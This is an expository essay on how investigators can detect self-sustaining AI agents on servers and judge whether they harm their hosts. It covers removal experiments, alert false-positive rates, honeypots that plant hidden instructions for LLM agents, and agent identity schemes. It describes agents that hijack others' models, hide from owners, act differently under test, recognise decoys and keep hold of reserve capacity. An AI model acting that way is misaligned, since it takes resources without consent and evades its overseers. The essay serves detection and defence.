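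An agent that repairs its host may be a mutualist, or it may be a parasite shutting out rivals. Suppose an agent patches a security hole and stays on the server:

| State of the server | Expected yearly loss from break-ins | Yearly cost of hosting the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, no agent | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Patch and agent | $50 | $120 | $170 |
| Patch without the agent | $50 | $0 | $50 |

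The owner is $130 a year better off than if the agent had never arrived, but would now save $120 a year by removing it and keeping the patch. Restoring an old copy of the whole disk would remove the patch along with the agent, which would make the agent look useful. The investigator therefore has to specify what the test removes.

Payment can also be a misleading signal, because the money or the model access behind it may be stolen. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec found an attack agent that hijacks other people's AI models. If such an agent rented a server legitimately, the server's owner would profit, but the owner of the hijacked model account would be charged for the agent's use of the model.

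Concealment is common among legitimate agents. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 21 of 30 deployed agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. They may have good reason to do so, since *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) concludes that declaring oneself an agent remains a liability until agents can prove what they are. Hiding from the host's owner is more suspicious than hiding from websites, because an agent that has the owner's consent has little to gain from it.

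Agents may also behave differently during a test than afterwards, particularly since strong penalties can favor agents that only appear to behave well. Owners would learn more from unannounced tests of whether an agent yields resources or stays within its budget when computing is scarce.

### Running a removal test on real servers

Investigators can measure an agent's effect by removing it from a random selection of the servers that carry it and comparing them with the rest. The selection should be random because owners usually clean machines that have just given trouble. Many of those machines would have recovered anyway, so comparing them before and after removal would exaggerate the harm the agent does. Removal often involves a restart, which can speed up a server by itself, so investigators should restart the other servers too and make sure the agent is still running on them.

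The test needs enough servers to detect the harm that matters. Suppose monthly costs vary between servers with a standard deviation of $40, and the agent adds $5. Investigators would need about 1,000 servers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they also adjusted for each server's costs in the month before the test, and those costs had a 0.9 correlation with the later ones, they would need only about 190 in each group.

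A test can find no difference between the groups even when the agent is not indifferent. With 190 servers in each group, the margin of error would be about $3.50 per server a month, so a measured difference of zero would rule out a harm of $5 but not one of $2. A $2 harm would come to $2.4 million a year across 100,000 servers. Before the test, investigators should state the smallest harm they care about and make the groups large enough to rule it out.

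Agents that move between servers would spoil the comparison. If agents from the cleaned servers moved to the others, those would become more crowded and the test would overstate the harm. If agents returned to the cleaned servers, it would understate the harm. Investigators can reduce both problems by assigning whole networks at random, at the price of a larger test. Servers on the same network tend to have similar costs, so each extra one adds less information. The required number of servers rises by a factor of

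1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of servers per network and r is the correlation between the costs of servers on the same network. With 50 servers per network and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. Each group would then need about 660 servers, or 14 networks.

Assigning whole networks also helps reveal harm to third parties, who bore most of the damage from the Slammer worm. Among machines that never carried the agent, investigators could compare those on networks that still have it with those on networks that have lost it. They would also need to record complaints and losses from outside those networks, such as those caused by attacks the agents launched, and report each party's result separately.

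The hardest requirement to meet is a long enough period of observation. Biological invaders can stay rare for decades before they spread, and an owner cannot sensibly leave an unauthorized agent in place for even a year to observe its effects. But a company with 600 infected servers may need six weeks to clean them all. If it cleans 100 a week in random order, it can compare the cleaned servers with those still waiting, without delaying the work. This comparison can detect immediate harm but not harm that develops slowly. If owners have agreed to host an agent, investigators could place it on a random selection of servers and follow them for years.

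### Costs that a short test would miss

An agent can look mutualistic from a month's bills and still cost the computer's owner more than it pays. Suppose it pays $10 a month for computing that the owner would otherwise waste, but stores passwords carelessly, which raises the yearly chance of a break-in from 1% to 2%. If a break-in costs $20,000, the added risk costs the owner an average of $200 a year, more than the $120 the agent pays.

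A month-long test with the agent on 200 servers would produce only about 0.17 extra break-ins on average, so investigators would probably see none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, they would need about 2,300 servers in each group for a full year. They could more quickly check for things that make break-ins easier, such as exposed passwords, new ways to log in and disabled security updates.

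An agent can also use up capacity that an owner appears not to need. Suppose a company keeps reserve servers for equipment failures, which happen once every two years on average, and an agent fills those servers. If the agent does not free them during a failure, the resulting outage costs the company $50,000, or an average of $25,000 a year. A month-long test has only about a 4% chance of including a failure, but the company could simulate a failure and time how long the agent takes to free the servers. An agent that stops after ten minutes would still fail the test if customers' requests expired after 30 seconds.

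### Looking for parasites in flows of information

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) propose identifying parasitic AI by measuring which way information flows. They simulated a person who can either investigate a task directly, which takes effort, or ask a machine that learns about the task only through the person. They call the relation parasitic if the person relies on the machine so much that investigating becomes harder.

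They used three measures. *Entropy* is the uncertainty about a system's state, and for two equally likely states it is one bit. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one party's state reduces uncertainty about the other's:

I(S; M) = Σ p(s, m) log [p(s, m) / (p(s)p(m))]

Here s is the state of the person's knowledge, m is the state of the machine, and the sum covers every combination of the two. If each state is 0 or 1 half the time, the mutual information is one bit when they always match and zero when they are unrelated. It is the same in both directions, so it cannot show who is using whom. *Transfer entropy* has a direction. In its simplest form, the flow from person to machine is

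T = H(next m | current m) − H(next m | current m, current s)

where H is entropy and the vertical bar means "given". This is how much the person's current state helps predict the machine's next one, beyond what the machine's own current state already reveals.

In one simulated case, averaged over 50 runs, the machine's entropy fell while the person's stayed high, and far more information flowed from person to machine than back. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as parasitic behavior, but they had set the machine's influence on the person close to zero, which accounts for some of the asymmetry. They have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data and plan user studies to do so. The result shows what the measures would look like in an imagined relationship, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is a parasite.

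A one-way flow of information is also different from harm, because a person who tells a machine something still knows it. The measure could be badly misleading if applied to an agent on a server. If the agent watched the server's workload and stopped whenever the owner needed the processor, information would flow almost entirely from host to agent. But the agent would have almost no effect on the host, so the relation would be indifferent.

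In *Parasitic Masquerade* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2026), the same researchers came closer to a removal test. They modeled expert and casual users alongside cooperative and extractive machines. In the parasitic scenario, casual users seemed to learn successfully, reaching high levels of knowledge and becoming less uncertain, but their beliefs came from the machines rather than their own investigation. The researchers then deleted the links between people and machines, solved the model again and measured how far each side's average path changed. The machines depended more on the people in the parasitic scenarios than in the mutualistic one.

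This comparison measures the size of the influence but not whether it helped, because it ignores the direction of the change. A machine that raised people's knowledge by 0.2 would score the same as one that lowered it by 0.2. The researchers also note that opposite effects on experts and casual users partly canceled out in the average.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Owners have to find an agent before they can test what removing it does. Suppose one in 10,000 programs running in a data center is an unauthorized agent, and a detector catches 95% of these agents but also flags 1% of everything else. Among a million programs:

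| | Programs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized agents | 100 | 95 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Of the 10,094 alerts, 95 (0.9%) are correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend almost 18 hours for every agent they find. If the company instead deletes everything the detector flags, it will destroy about 105 legitimate programs for each agent it removes, and might do more damage than the agents would have done.

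A second check with the same accuracy would leave about 90 agents and 100 other programs, so 47% of the remaining alerts would be correct. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both looked for heavy use of a language model, they would flag the same legitimate agents. For half of a single detector's alerts to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

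### Decoys for AI attackers

A decoy server, or *honeypot*, avoids much of this problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect almost no false alarms from decoys inside a company's network. They suggest placing decoys near what a self-sustaining agent would need, such as AI processors, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

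Ordinary attack programs constantly contact decoys on the open internet, so AI agents are hard to pick out. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in the text that a decoy server shows visitors. An ordinary attack program ignores these instructions, but a language model may follow them. A person may follow them too, but usually takes several seconds, while the AI agents in the paper's tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Speed alone would not identify an AI agent, because most ordinary attack programs are just as fast.

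The decoys recorded 8.1 million interactions in about three months, including eight from possible AI agents. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16.6 million interactions and 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both tests. The 14 were separate attempts from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the same agent counts for early 2026, when the total number of interactions had passed 21 million. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would have wrongly flagged more than 200,000 of those interactions.

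The small count does not show that AI attackers are rare everywhere. The original project used ten internet addresses. An agent that tried one random address per second would take nearly 14 years on average to reach one of them, although the researchers listed their decoys on search engines that hackers use. Agents may also recognize a decoy. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an attack agent correctly identified open-source decoys in 97% of cases when its instructions described the clues and 19% when they did not. The paper also found that hidden instructions work unreliably against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, so a flat count could mean that newer agents no longer follow them.

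Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that offer what look like valuable credentials. To get them, a visitor has to name the model it runs on and write explanations of the kind a company might require before a change to its systems, so the method doesn't rely on an agent obeying hidden instructions. The agent gave at least one false name in 32% of laboratory runs, so the researchers also compared writing style. Using both the names and the style, they identified the right model out of 15 with about 90% accuracy. The writing still gave useful evidence when they told six models to conceal their identity.

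This method could help investigators track a lineage across many hosts. It does not identify an individual agent, because copies of one model write alike, and its accuracy in real attacks is still unknown. Investigators also cannot tell from the model's name whether anyone controls the agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues regard telling whether an agent is under human control as an unsolved problem.

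Other decoys imitate the computing that an agent might steal. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, set up four fake servers that appeared to run open-weight models without requiring a password. In 84 days between June and September 2026, they recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most visitors only searched for servers and listed their models, but some tried to install cryptocurrency miners or exhaust the server's resources. These visits confirm demand for unguarded AI servers, whether or not any visitors were self-sustaining agents.

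### What an agent's identity can show

A well-behaved agent might make itself recognizable to websites by using Web Bot Auth. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how an automated program signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the program's operator has published. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

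A valid signature shows who holds the key, but not what is using the key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's verified identity, so the signature does not establish that a language model is involved. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that attackers may steal or frequently change identities, and that agents running on an attacker's own copy of a model will mostly lack them. They expect identities to be more useful for sorting traffic and for noticing when a known agent acts outside its declared role.

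Most of these schemes assume that a company vouches for the agent, but a self-sustaining agent may have no such company. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes identities that agents manage themselves as they move between platforms, and *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes an identity document that others can check without trusting the agent's host. With a lasting identity, an agent could build a record of paying its bills and yielding when asked.

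That record would encourage good behavior only if losing it were expensive. If a new identity costs $5 and an agent can steal $48 worth of computing in a day, it gains by cheating and starting again under another name. Owners could change this by offering lower prices to agents with long records. An agent that discarded its identity would then lose years of discounts.

Standards for agent identity are still in development. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST, the US standards agency, listed what strong authentication means for an agent as an open question. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

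### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies could also look for agents among their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that they verify who is buying large amounts of computing and why, then watch for use that does not match the stated purpose. Providers already have much of the information they would need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) notes that they collect customer details and usage figures for billing and maintenance. Customers can disguise some kinds of work, though this probably reduces performance.

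These proposals mainly concern the training of powerful models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require large providers to check customers who exceed a set amount of computing. An agent that rented one processor for $2 an hour would probably fall far below any such limit. Lowering the limit enough to cover the agent would also cover many ordinary customers, and most of the resulting alerts would be false.

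Identity checks would also fail against an agent on a stolen account, because the account's real owner would already have passed them. A provider would do better to compare each account's current use with its past use and ask the customer about sudden changes, since the customer pays the bill and usually knows whether the work was theirs.
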